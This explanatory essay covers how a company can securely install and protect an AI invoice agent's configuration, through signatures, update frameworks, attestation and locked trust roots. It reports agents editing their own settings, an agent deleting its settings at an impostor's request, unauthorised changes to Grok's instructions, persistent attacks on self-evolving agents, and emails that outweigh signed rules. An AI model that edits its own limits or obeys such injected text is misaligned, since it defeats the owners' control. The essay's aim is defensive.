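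Kubernetes normally prevents people from granting permissions they don't hold themselves, so somebody has to start with full permissions that nobody granted. Its developers therefore wrote the name of one group, system:masters, into the program. Anyone whose certificate contains that name has full access, regardless of the roles assigned to them.

The agent could instead look up the finance director in the company's staff directory, which existed before the agent did. But somebody has to tell the agent which directory to trust, and the consultant could choose his own copy, so relying on a role only postpones the question by one step. Eventually the software has to accept something without looking it up, such as a particular key or certificate. The logic of Lampson and colleagues, which also covers how a machine starts up, needs such a starting point too.

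The company should therefore give the authority to an office and have the officeholder install the configuration with their own key. It could record that the finance director, identified by name and key, installed the agent in that capacity under a dated resolution. Her successor then inherits the right to change the configuration, and an auditor can still find out who installed it. When she leaves, the company has to replace her key, or she will still be able to change the configuration without the authority to do so.

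### What a good first configuration can lead to

An honest, authorised installer can still make a mistake, because the rules she installs may allow later changes she didn't foresee. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no general method can always detect whether rules allow such changes.

An *access matrix* represents a system as a table with a row for each subject (such as a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. The system also has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A starting matrix is *unsafe* for a right if some sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that didn't have it.

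In small cases, it can be easy to work out whether anyone will ever be able to gain a right. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* gives an example in which Alice owns a file that nobody may read. The only command that grants the right to read a file requires the person granting it to have that right already, so nobody will ever be able to read Alice's file. Similarly, a company that started with no administrators could never appoint one if only an existing administrator could make the appointment.

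Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is *undecidable* in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system and every starting matrix. They showed this by making an access matrix simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can carry out any computation. Each square of the machine's memory tape becomes a subject that "owns" the next one, which keeps the squares in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its square and, if the machine is reading that square, the machine's state. The commands change these rights just as the machine would change its tape.

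A particular right then appears only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it will, so none can tell for every matrix whether the right will leak. Harrison and colleagues add that even for some fixed set of commands, no algorithm can tell for every starting matrix whether the right will leak.

The question becomes decidable if each command is restricted to one operation, though Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems aren't very realistic, since one command couldn't both create a file and record its owner. Tripunitara and Li later found that part of the analysis of these systems wrongly ignored commands that delete things, and corrected it. The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, but computing the answer may take impractically long. Also in 1976, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational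 Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

Priya's company can therefore still prove that its own agent is safe in this sense. If the agent can't grant rights or create other agents, and only the finance director can edit the lists, a careful person could probably do it on paper. The result rules out a product that can check any configuration, with any rules for changing it, and always give the right answer. A real checker must sometimes report that it doesn't know, reject some safe configurations, or handle only restricted ones. Agents that create subagents and pass rights to them are harder to check, which is a good reason to limit how they do it.

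The test also depends on whom the company trusts. The finance director can give someone the right to pay, so a test that includes the director would always report a leak. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing reliable subjects from the matrix first. But if the company removes the consultant because it assumes he is honest, the test won't show what he could do if he isn't.

The matrix also covers only rights. An agent with no right to change its own limits may still get them changed by persuading someone who has that right.

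### Whether an agent may write its own rules

An agent can't write its first configuration, because it doesn't exist until there is a model and software to run it. But it could write the rest of its configuration, as OpenClaw's agents do when they fill in their own files, or draft the rules for a second agent.

Lee and Lee (2026) propose in *Subjects, Not Authors* that agents may draft rules but never publish them. They study *dataspaces*, in which organisations exchange data, such as customs documents, under agreements that software enforces. They use "author" to mean whoever makes a rule binding, even if someone else wrote it. A human has to approve an agent's draft before the system will enforce it. The approval is valid once, for a short time, and only for that exact text.

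The agent can't change the published rules, so its rights can't grow beyond what those rules grant, and the 1976 question has an easy answer. Lee and Lee call their proof of this "shallow by design" because they simply remove the agent's access to the publishing step. The agent can still influence the human who approves its drafts.

Lee and Lee made 90 single edits to an agreement and tested each on 344,512 requests to see how much a draft could slip past a reviewer. With no filter, 75 of the edits changed what the system allowed or required. They had designed a filter to send edits that weaken the rules to two approvers. The filter missed 33 of the 69 effective edits to the agreement's text when its conditions were read literally, but caught all 69 when they were read more broadly.

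The other six effective edits left the text unchanged and reclassified a piece of data, for example by moving a recipient's name from a protected category to a public one. All six passed the filter on both readings. The invoice agent could do something similar if its rules required approval for payments to "new suppliers". It could propose marking Harlow Packaging as an established supplier, which would remove the need for approval without changing the rule. The proposal would look like a correction to the supplier file.

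Lee and Lee would send every reclassification to the two approvers. This would have caught all six, but it requires a central registry that they have not yet built. They estimate that a central team would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations. A trade network could afford that, but each approver would still have a lot to read.

A first set of rules is harder to review than an edit, since there is no earlier version to compare it with. Lee and Lee therefore always send it to two approvers, with a checklist that includes having a human assign or confirm the category of every piece of data. They assume that the approvers are honest but have limited attention, and that the approval service can be trusted. Someone has to install that service too, and it shouldn't be an agent that the rules will govern.

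For an agent that moves money, the ban on publishing is well worth the delay. It lets the company identify when a human accepted the rules, which OpenClaw's self-written files don't. But if the agent drafts four hundred lines and the finance director approves them after skimming the first page, the agent has in practice written its own rules.

### Copies of the first agent

In biology, a *founder effect* occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their descendants inherit whatever was unusual about them. Groups of agents can similarly inherit a first configuration. Suppose the company copies its invoice agent for purchasing, travel and payroll while the consultant's address is still on the list of people to obey. If each of the four agents then creates three helpers with the same list, sixteen agents obey the consultant, and deleting his address from the original fixes only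 one of them.

Agents can also inherit rules without being copies. An agent that joins a group late may find a shared document already in force, like the "constitution" in *Agents of Chaos*, and follow it because the others do. Whoever first wrote the document then influences agents they never installed.

Agents that modify themselves make this worse. Lin, Deng and colleagues argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that such agents can turn a passing attack into a lasting one by writing it into their memory or tools, and can then spread it to other agents that share their knowledge. All 40 attacks the researchers tried on Hermes, an open-source framework for such agents, persisted. They tested only deliberate attacks, so their result doesn't show how often an honest mistake at installation would spread.

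The company can limit the damage by recording which configuration each agent came from, so that it can find every copy when it discovers an error. It should also treat each copy as a new installation, since nobody has approved the invoice agent's settings for running the payroll.

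## Protecting the first configuration against tampering

Suppose the directors of Priya's company have decided who may install the invoice agent, and the finance director has approved a settings file. The file limits payments to $10,000, requires the agent to obey the accounts-payable manager, and specifies the staff directory that identifies that manager. Somebody could still change the file before the agent reads it, or change what the agent does with it afterwards.

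### From draft to running agent

A configuration passes through four stages, and different people can alter it at each.

| Stage | What happens | Who could alter the configuration | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | The consultant drafts the settings and the finance director approves them | The consultant, colleagues with access to the draft, an agent that helps to write it | Review, followed by a signature |
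| Delivered | The file travels to the data centre along with the vendor's software | The vendor's staff, suppliers of tools, anyone who controls the download server | Signature checks and a public log |
| Loaded | A program reads the file and starts the agent | The machine's administrators, the cloud provider, whoever supplied the loading program | Attestation |
| Running | The agent pays invoices and saves notes | The agent itself, anyone who can persuade it, administrators | Write restrictions |

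The company needs all of these protections. The finance director's signature doesn't help if an administrator edits the file after the software has checked it. Blocking all changes to a running agent's settings also preserves any mistakes they started with.

Suppliers are easy to overlook because what they supply may not look like configuration. A *skill* is a package of instructions and scripts for a procedure, such as reading one vendor's invoices. Its text goes into the model's input, so a malicious skill can redirect the agent much as a malicious settings file can. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) cites a survey that found at least one vulnerability in about 26% of community-shared skills. A vulnerability may be an honest mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how many skills were malicious, but it is high enough to justify checking them.

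### The change to Grok's instructions

Insiders are harder to guard against because they already have access. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they asked. Gizmodo quotes xAI as saying that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to the instructions for Grok's replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

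xAI already had a review process for such changes, and said that this one had circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change and promised further checks to stop employees from altering the instructions without review. It also said it was publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change, as IT-Online reports. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

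The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. In July, the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published on a US Senate website, asked the company which of the promised checks it had put in place.

This is xAI's own account, and the company had an interest in blaming a rogue change. If the account is right, xAI had a review rule, but the system that supplied Grok's instructions accepted unreviewed text. A system that rejected instructions without two reviewers' signatures would have been much harder to get around, because whoever made the change would have needed a second person's key.

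Publishing Grok's instructions gives only limited protection, because readers can't tell whether Grok is running the published text. They can object to a change that xAI publishes, but an insider who gets around the review could change the instructions Grok runs and leave the public copy untouched.

### What a signature shows

The finance director's software signs the settings file by computing the file's fingerprint and combining it with her private key, which only she should have. The loading program holds the matching public key and uses it to check the signature against the file. The check fails if anybody has changed the file since she signed it. A valid signature shows that someone with her private key signed exactly this file.

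A signature doesn't show that the file is sound. If the consultant's address is on the list of people the agent should obey and the signer doesn't notice, her signature is still valid. It could even mislead a later reviewer into thinking she had checked the list.

Metere argues that software should treat every skill as untrusted until somebody has verified how it behaves, whoever signed it. He proposes recording one of four levels in each skill's signed description:

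- *Unverified* is the default. A human must approve every irreversible action the agent takes while using the skill.
- *Declared* means that a trusted signer has read the skill and vouches that it does only what its description lists. The agent may take the listed actions without asking.
- *Tested* means that the skill has also passed trials with agents that were trying to cause damage.
- *Formal* means that software has proved that the skill stays within its description. Metere calls this level aspirational.

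The levels are meant to reduce the number of actions people must approve, so that they don't approve them by reflex. But at the "declared" level, the agent can make irreversible payments because one person read a document and thought it looked safe. The company would be wise to require the "tested" level for an agent with access to a bank account.

A signature also remains valid after the file is out of date. Suppose last year's settings allowed payments up to $50,000. An attacker who can't forge the finance director's signature could deliver last year's file, which she signed, and it would pass the check.

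### Public logs

Someone who steals the finance director's private key can sign false settings that pass every signature check. A public log makes the forgery hard to hide. The log is a list that grows only at the end, and anyone who checks it can detect a removed or altered entry. The loading program accepts a settings file only with proof that the file's fingerprint is in the log, so the thief must publish the false file's fingerprint there, and the finance director can notice an entry she didn't make.

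The log contains only fingerprints, so the company doesn't have to reveal its payment limits. But somebody has to read the entries, and the agent may already be using the false settings by the time anyone notices. If the company checks the log once a day and the bank enforces a daily limit of $30,000, the thief might steal about $30,000. The log's operator could also show one version to the finance director and another to the agent, so independent parties need to compare what they see.

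Sigstore, an open-source project with free tools for signing software, runs a log of this kind. *Best practices for signature verifcation* (Funk, 2025) quotes a message in which Simon Josefsson credits Sigstore and a similar project with realising that signatures without transparency are not effective against practical attacks. His claim seems too strong, since a signature check alone will stop an attacker who controls only the download server. It is much closer to the truth when the attacker has stolen the signing key.

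### Roles and keys in The Update Framework

The Update Framework is a specification for delivering software updates safely, and it works for any kind of file, including an agent's settings. It also combines roles and persons. The software trusts roles, and each role consists of a list of keys and a *threshold*, the number of those keys that must sign. The table shows how Priya's company might fill the four main roles.

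| Role | What it signs | Possible key-holders |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and thresholds for every role | Five senior people, any three of whom must sign |
| Targets | Fingerprints and sizes of the files that the agent may load | The finance director and the accounts-payable manager, who must both sign |
| Snapshot | Version numbers of the current lists of files | A member of the IT staff |
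| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | An automatic program |

The loading program's rule, "accept files signed by the targets role", doesn't name Priya or Daniel, so the company can keep it when Daniel takes over. Each signature still comes from one key, so if each key has one holder, the company can tell who signed. *Signing Keys*, part of the documentation for Repository Service for TUF, which implements the framework, counts root keys by the number of people who administer them. However, Uptane, a related standard for vehicles, defines a role as a human or machine responsible for signing a certain type of information.

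The version numbers and expiry dates stop an attacker from passing off last year's settings as current. The loading program refuses any list with a lower version number than one it has accepted. It also refuses expired lists, so an attacker can't hide a new configuration from it indefinitely. The snapshot stops an attacker from combining files from different dates, such as this month's instructions with an old list of tools.

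The targets role can delegate part of its trust. For example, it could let the supplier of the payment tool sign only the files in the tool's own folder. The supplier could then release updates without being able to replace the list of people the agent obeys. It could still release a harmful update to its own tool.

None of this protects the first root file. Each later root file must be signed with keys listed in the previous one, but the first has no predecessor. The Update Framework assumes that a good copy came with the software by some other trusted route, and states that it provides no way to establish that initial trust. In the framework's Python software, *updater.py* describes the trusted local root file as the source of trust for everything else it checks. The finance director might carry the file to the data centre herself, or read its fingerprint over the phone to whoever is installing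 it. She should not download it from the same server as the settings it protects, because an attacker who controlled that server could replace both.

Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* announced a live-streamed ceremony for 18 June 2021 at which five key-holders would create keys on hardware devices and sign the project's first root file. Sigstore asked viewers to check the signatures and spread copies as widely as possible. Those copies would make it harder for anyone to replace the file later without being noticed. A private company would probably not want an audience, but it could leave copies of its first configuration's fingerprint with its auditor and its lawyer.

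### How much three signatures out of five help

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of each root signer's key, and success with one doesn't affect his chances with the others. With a single signer, he succeeds 5% of the time. If the company needs three signatures out of five, he has to obtain at least three keys:

> P(three or more) = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

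The first term covers the ten ways of obtaining exactly three keys, the second covers the five ways of obtaining four, and the third covers obtaining all five. The total is about 0.12%, or 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 for a single signer.

A higher threshold would be even safer against theft, but harder to meet when signers are on holiday or have lost their keys. The last column below assumes that each signer has a 10% chance of being unavailable on a given day, again independently.

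| Signatures needed, out of five | Attacker succeeds | Company can't sign that day |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| Two | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| Five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring only one signature out of five is less secure than having a single signer, because an attacker can use any of five keys. Requiring all five is almost impossible to defeat, but the company would be unable to sign on two days out of five. On these illustrative figures, requiring three looks like a reasonable compromise.

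The calculation depends heavily on the attacker's chances being independent. Suppose all five signers keep their keys on laptops managed by the same IT system, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over that system. His overall chance of success is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high as before. Adding more signers with laptops on that system can't bring it below 1%.

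A shared employer has a similar effect. Sigstore planned to require a majority of its five key-holders for later changes. Two worked for Red Hat, and the others worked for Google, New York University and Purdue University. An attacker who had obtained both Red Hat employees' keys, perhaps by breaking into the company, would have needed only one more for a majority. If the attacker had a 5% chance of obtaining each of the other three keys, the chance of getting at least one would have been 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

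According to Sigstore, all five key-holders also used the same brand of hardware key, YubiKey, so a serious flaw in that product might have exposed every root key at once.

All the obvious signers at Priya's company are its employees. A chief executive who can pressure three of them can get any configuration signed without stealing anything. Adding an outside signer, such as a non-executive director who keeps her key on her own equipment, would help only if the threshold were too high for the employees to reach without her. The company then couldn't change the root file when she was unavailable.

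### Replacing a lost or hostile signer

If one of the five signers loses her key, the other four can still provide the three signatures needed for a new root file that lists a replacement key. The Update Framework requires the new file to have enough signatures to meet both the old file's threshold and its own. For example, if the old file required two signatures and the new one requires three, at least two keys on the old list and three on the new list must be used to sign. The old signatures show that the previous signers approved the handover, and the new ones show that the new signers have working keys.

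An agent that was switched off during several such changes can catch up, because its loading program downloads each version of the root file in turn and checks it against the previous one. The program never has to accept an unfamiliar key based only on the latest file.

Sigstore's *root-signing* documentation records that Luke Hinds, one of the first five key-holders, stepped down in July 2022 and Joshua Lock took his place. The threshold remained three signatures out of five. Lock had his own key, so a signature still showed which of them had made it.

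A hostile signer can't install anything alone or stop the other four from removing him. But if he controls the download server, he can withhold the new root file, and the agent will keep counting his signature until the old file expires. Setting an earlier expiry date reduces this risk but requires the signers to meet more often. Sigstore planned a meeting every four months, partly to find out whether anyone had lost a device.

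The procedure fails if attackers obtain three keys, because they can then remove the honest signers and appoint themselves. In that case, The Update Framework advises assuming that they have already installed malware on the affected machines, and warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible. Losing three keys is less dangerous but leaves the company without enough signatures for a new root file. In both cases somebody has to deliver a new root file by a trusted route, as at the first installation. After an attack, the machines also need rebuilding.

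### Attestation and the first policy in PS-UIE

Signatures protect the agent only if the program that loads it checks them. An administrator could replace that program with one that skips the check and reports success. Attestation helps a remote verifier detect this. The machine's hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it, and the verifier can then compare that fingerprint with the expected one.

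Attestation at start-up shows what the machine loaded, but not who approved it. A machine could accurately attest that it is running settings with the consultant's address in them. The attestation also becomes outdated as soon as the machine loads something else.

*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) addresses both problems for confidential virtual machines. These are rented cloud computers whose memory the hardware encrypts and protects, so that the tenant doesn't have to trust the cloud provider's software. PS-UIE places a small monitor at the machine's highest privilege level, above the operating system. When a program file is about to run, the operating system calls the monitor, which computes the file's fingerprint and looks it up in a policy listing what to allow or deny.

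Until the first policy arrives, the monitor has no list to enforce. PS-UIE installs that policy as follows:

1. The monitor starts without a policy and records the fingerprints of the programs that run.
2. A trusted third party obtains a signed report of these records and compares them with the fingerprints it expects.
3. If they match, it signs a first policy and ties it to a code that summarises the records it has just checked.
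4. The monitor checks the signature, a counter that rules out old policies, and the summary code. If all three are right, it installs the policy and starts to enforce it. Otherwise it installs nothing.

The monitor updates the summary code each time it adds a record:

> new code = Hash(old code, fingerprint of the new record)

Each code depends on every earlier record, so deleting, editing or reordering records changes the final code. The verifier also sends a new random number with each request, and the machine includes that number in its signed reply, so an attacker can't pass off an old reply as new.

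Tying the policy to the code matters because the machine might change while the third party is reviewing the report. If the machine records the start of another program in the meantime, the codes no longer match and the monitor rejects the policy. The first policy therefore takes effect only on a machine in the state that the third party examined. The attestation shows what the machine loaded and the signature shows who approved it, but someone still has to choose the trusted third party.

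Mao and Chang tested the system's speed but did not test it against attacks, so they support its security only by argument. With enforcement on, a 4-kilobyte program took 1.11 times as long to start as usual, and a 1-megabyte program took 9.19 times as long. The delay would hardly matter for an invoice agent that starts once and runs for weeks, but it could noticeably slow a coding agent that launches thousands of programs a day.

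A weakness in the security argument is that Mao and Chang assume the operating system queries the monitor each time. An attacker who controlled the operating system might avoid the check by skipping the query.

PS-UIE covers program files but not text. An agent's instructions are text that a program reads, so an attacker could rewrite them without changing any fingerprint the monitor checks. To protect the invoice agent's settings, the company would need the loading program to fingerprint the settings file too, and to refuse to start the agent if the file's fingerprint was not on an approved list.

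### Keeping the agent out of its own rules

Once the agent is running, it may have more opportunities than anyone else to alter its configuration. In one case from 2026, the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested edited their own settings files in permissive modes. In another, an agent in *Agents of Chaos* deleted its settings files because someone posing as its owner asked it to. Shapira and colleagues suggested fixing this by putting the owner's permanent identifier in the instructions, but in a set-up like theirs the agent could edit the instructions file too.

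The simplest remedy is to run the agent under an account that can read the agent's settings but not change them. The operating system then blocks any edit the agent attempts, even if someone has persuaded the agent to try. An administrator can still change the settings, and the agent might persuade one to do so.

Metere describes a stricter arrangement built around a *trust root*, which here means the list of people whose signatures the software accepts. It works like this:

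1. When the software starts, it loads the trust root. Each entry gives a signer's public key and the most sensitive class of skill that person may sign.
2. It locks the trust root before reading any skill, any output from the model or any network traffic. Attempts to add or remove a signer now produce an error.
3. It checks each skill's signature against the trust root and confirms that the signer had the right to approve a skill of that kind. It rejects any skill that fails.
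4. It freezes the set of loaded skills until the next restart.
5. If the agent tries to edit a loaded skill, a person or a policy that the operator has set must approve or deny the edit. The software logs the attempt either way, with fingerprints from before and after. An approved edit counts as a new skill, which somebody must verify before the next session.

The main idea is that the software locks the list of trusted signers before it reads any email, so a supplier's email can't persuade the agent to trust a new one. Metere also forbids any switch that turns the lock off, since staff under pressure would be tempted to use it.

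The lock preserves bad entries as well as good ones. If the consultant's key is on the list at start-up, his signature counts for the whole session. The company can't remove a signer it has stopped trusting without restarting the software, and Metere lists removing skills whose signer loses trust mid-session as an open problem. The company must also protect the stored copy of the list. If the agent can edit that copy while running, it can choose the signers for the next session.

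Metere reports two sets of tests, mainly of a check that compares the software's log of approved actions with what has actually changed. Neither set tried to break the lock. In 27,000 simulated runs, the check caught every fault that the test program introduced and raised no false alarms. Metere had already proved that the check would detect these four kinds of fault, so the result mostly confirms that the program works as designed.

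In the other test, language models from ten families generated 9,724 messages, about half of them meant as attacks. The open-source version of the software blocked 76.3% of the attacks and none of the legitimate messages. Metere says the missed attacks contained nothing harmful, for example because the model had refused to write one. He works for Enclawed, the company behind the software, so an independent replication would be useful.

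Metere acknowledges that his check compares which action the agent took and which file it affected, but not what it wrote. This gap is important for settings files because if Daniel approves adding one line and the agent adds a different one, the log and the file system still match. A company that lets an agent edit any part of its configuration should therefore have the approver sign the exact text, as Lee and Lee require for drafted rules.

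### Trusting the tools

Even a perfect review of the settings file doesn't establish that the program reading it hasn't been tampered with. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic demonstration in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a compiler that secretly added a back door whenever it translated Unix's login program. When it translated a new version of itself, it added the code for both tricks to that version. He could then delete that code from the compiler's source text, and the translated compiler would keep reproducing it.

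Someone who read the source code of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong with either. Reading source code is still useful, because most tampering is much cruder than this. But it provides evidence about the running program only if the reviewer can also trust the tools that processed the code.

For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a loading program that reads the approved list of people to obey and silently adds one more. The signature on the settings file would still be valid. Attestation would show which loading program had run, but the expected fingerprint would probably come from the vendor who built it. The company could ask two firms to build the program separately from the same source code, using unrelated compilers, and to investigate any difference in how the two versions behave. An attacker would then have to corrupt both sets of tools in the same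 way.

This remedy is harder to apply to the language model, which also processes the settings. Few organisations could afford to train a large model twice, and the two copies would differ even if nobody had tampered with either. Metere cites research in which backdoors hidden in signed code-completion models evaded strong detection methods. A signature on a model shows that the copy in use is the one its developer released. To judge how the model behaves, the company still has to rely on the developer and on its own tests.

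### Intact instructions that later text outweighs

An attacker may not need to change the configuration. When the agent in *Agents of Chaos* accepted the impostor, its instructions still named its real owner, so a check of the files would have found them intact.

Suppose the signed settings contain the sentence "Pay only into accounts listed in the supplier file." The agent may then read forty emails, including a long one arguing that Harlow Packaging's new account is an exception. The signed sentence is unchanged, but it is now one of thousands the model has read, and nothing guarantees that the model will give it more weight than the email.

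Repeating the important instructions just before each payment may help, but like training, it only makes a failure less likely. Ordinary software can more reliably enforce the rules that would cost the company the most if broken. For example, the payment software can take account numbers only from the supplier file. Ordinary software can't enforce an instruction such as "query any invoice that looks unusual", because it calls for judgment, so the company has to expect that a well-written email will sometimes get around it.
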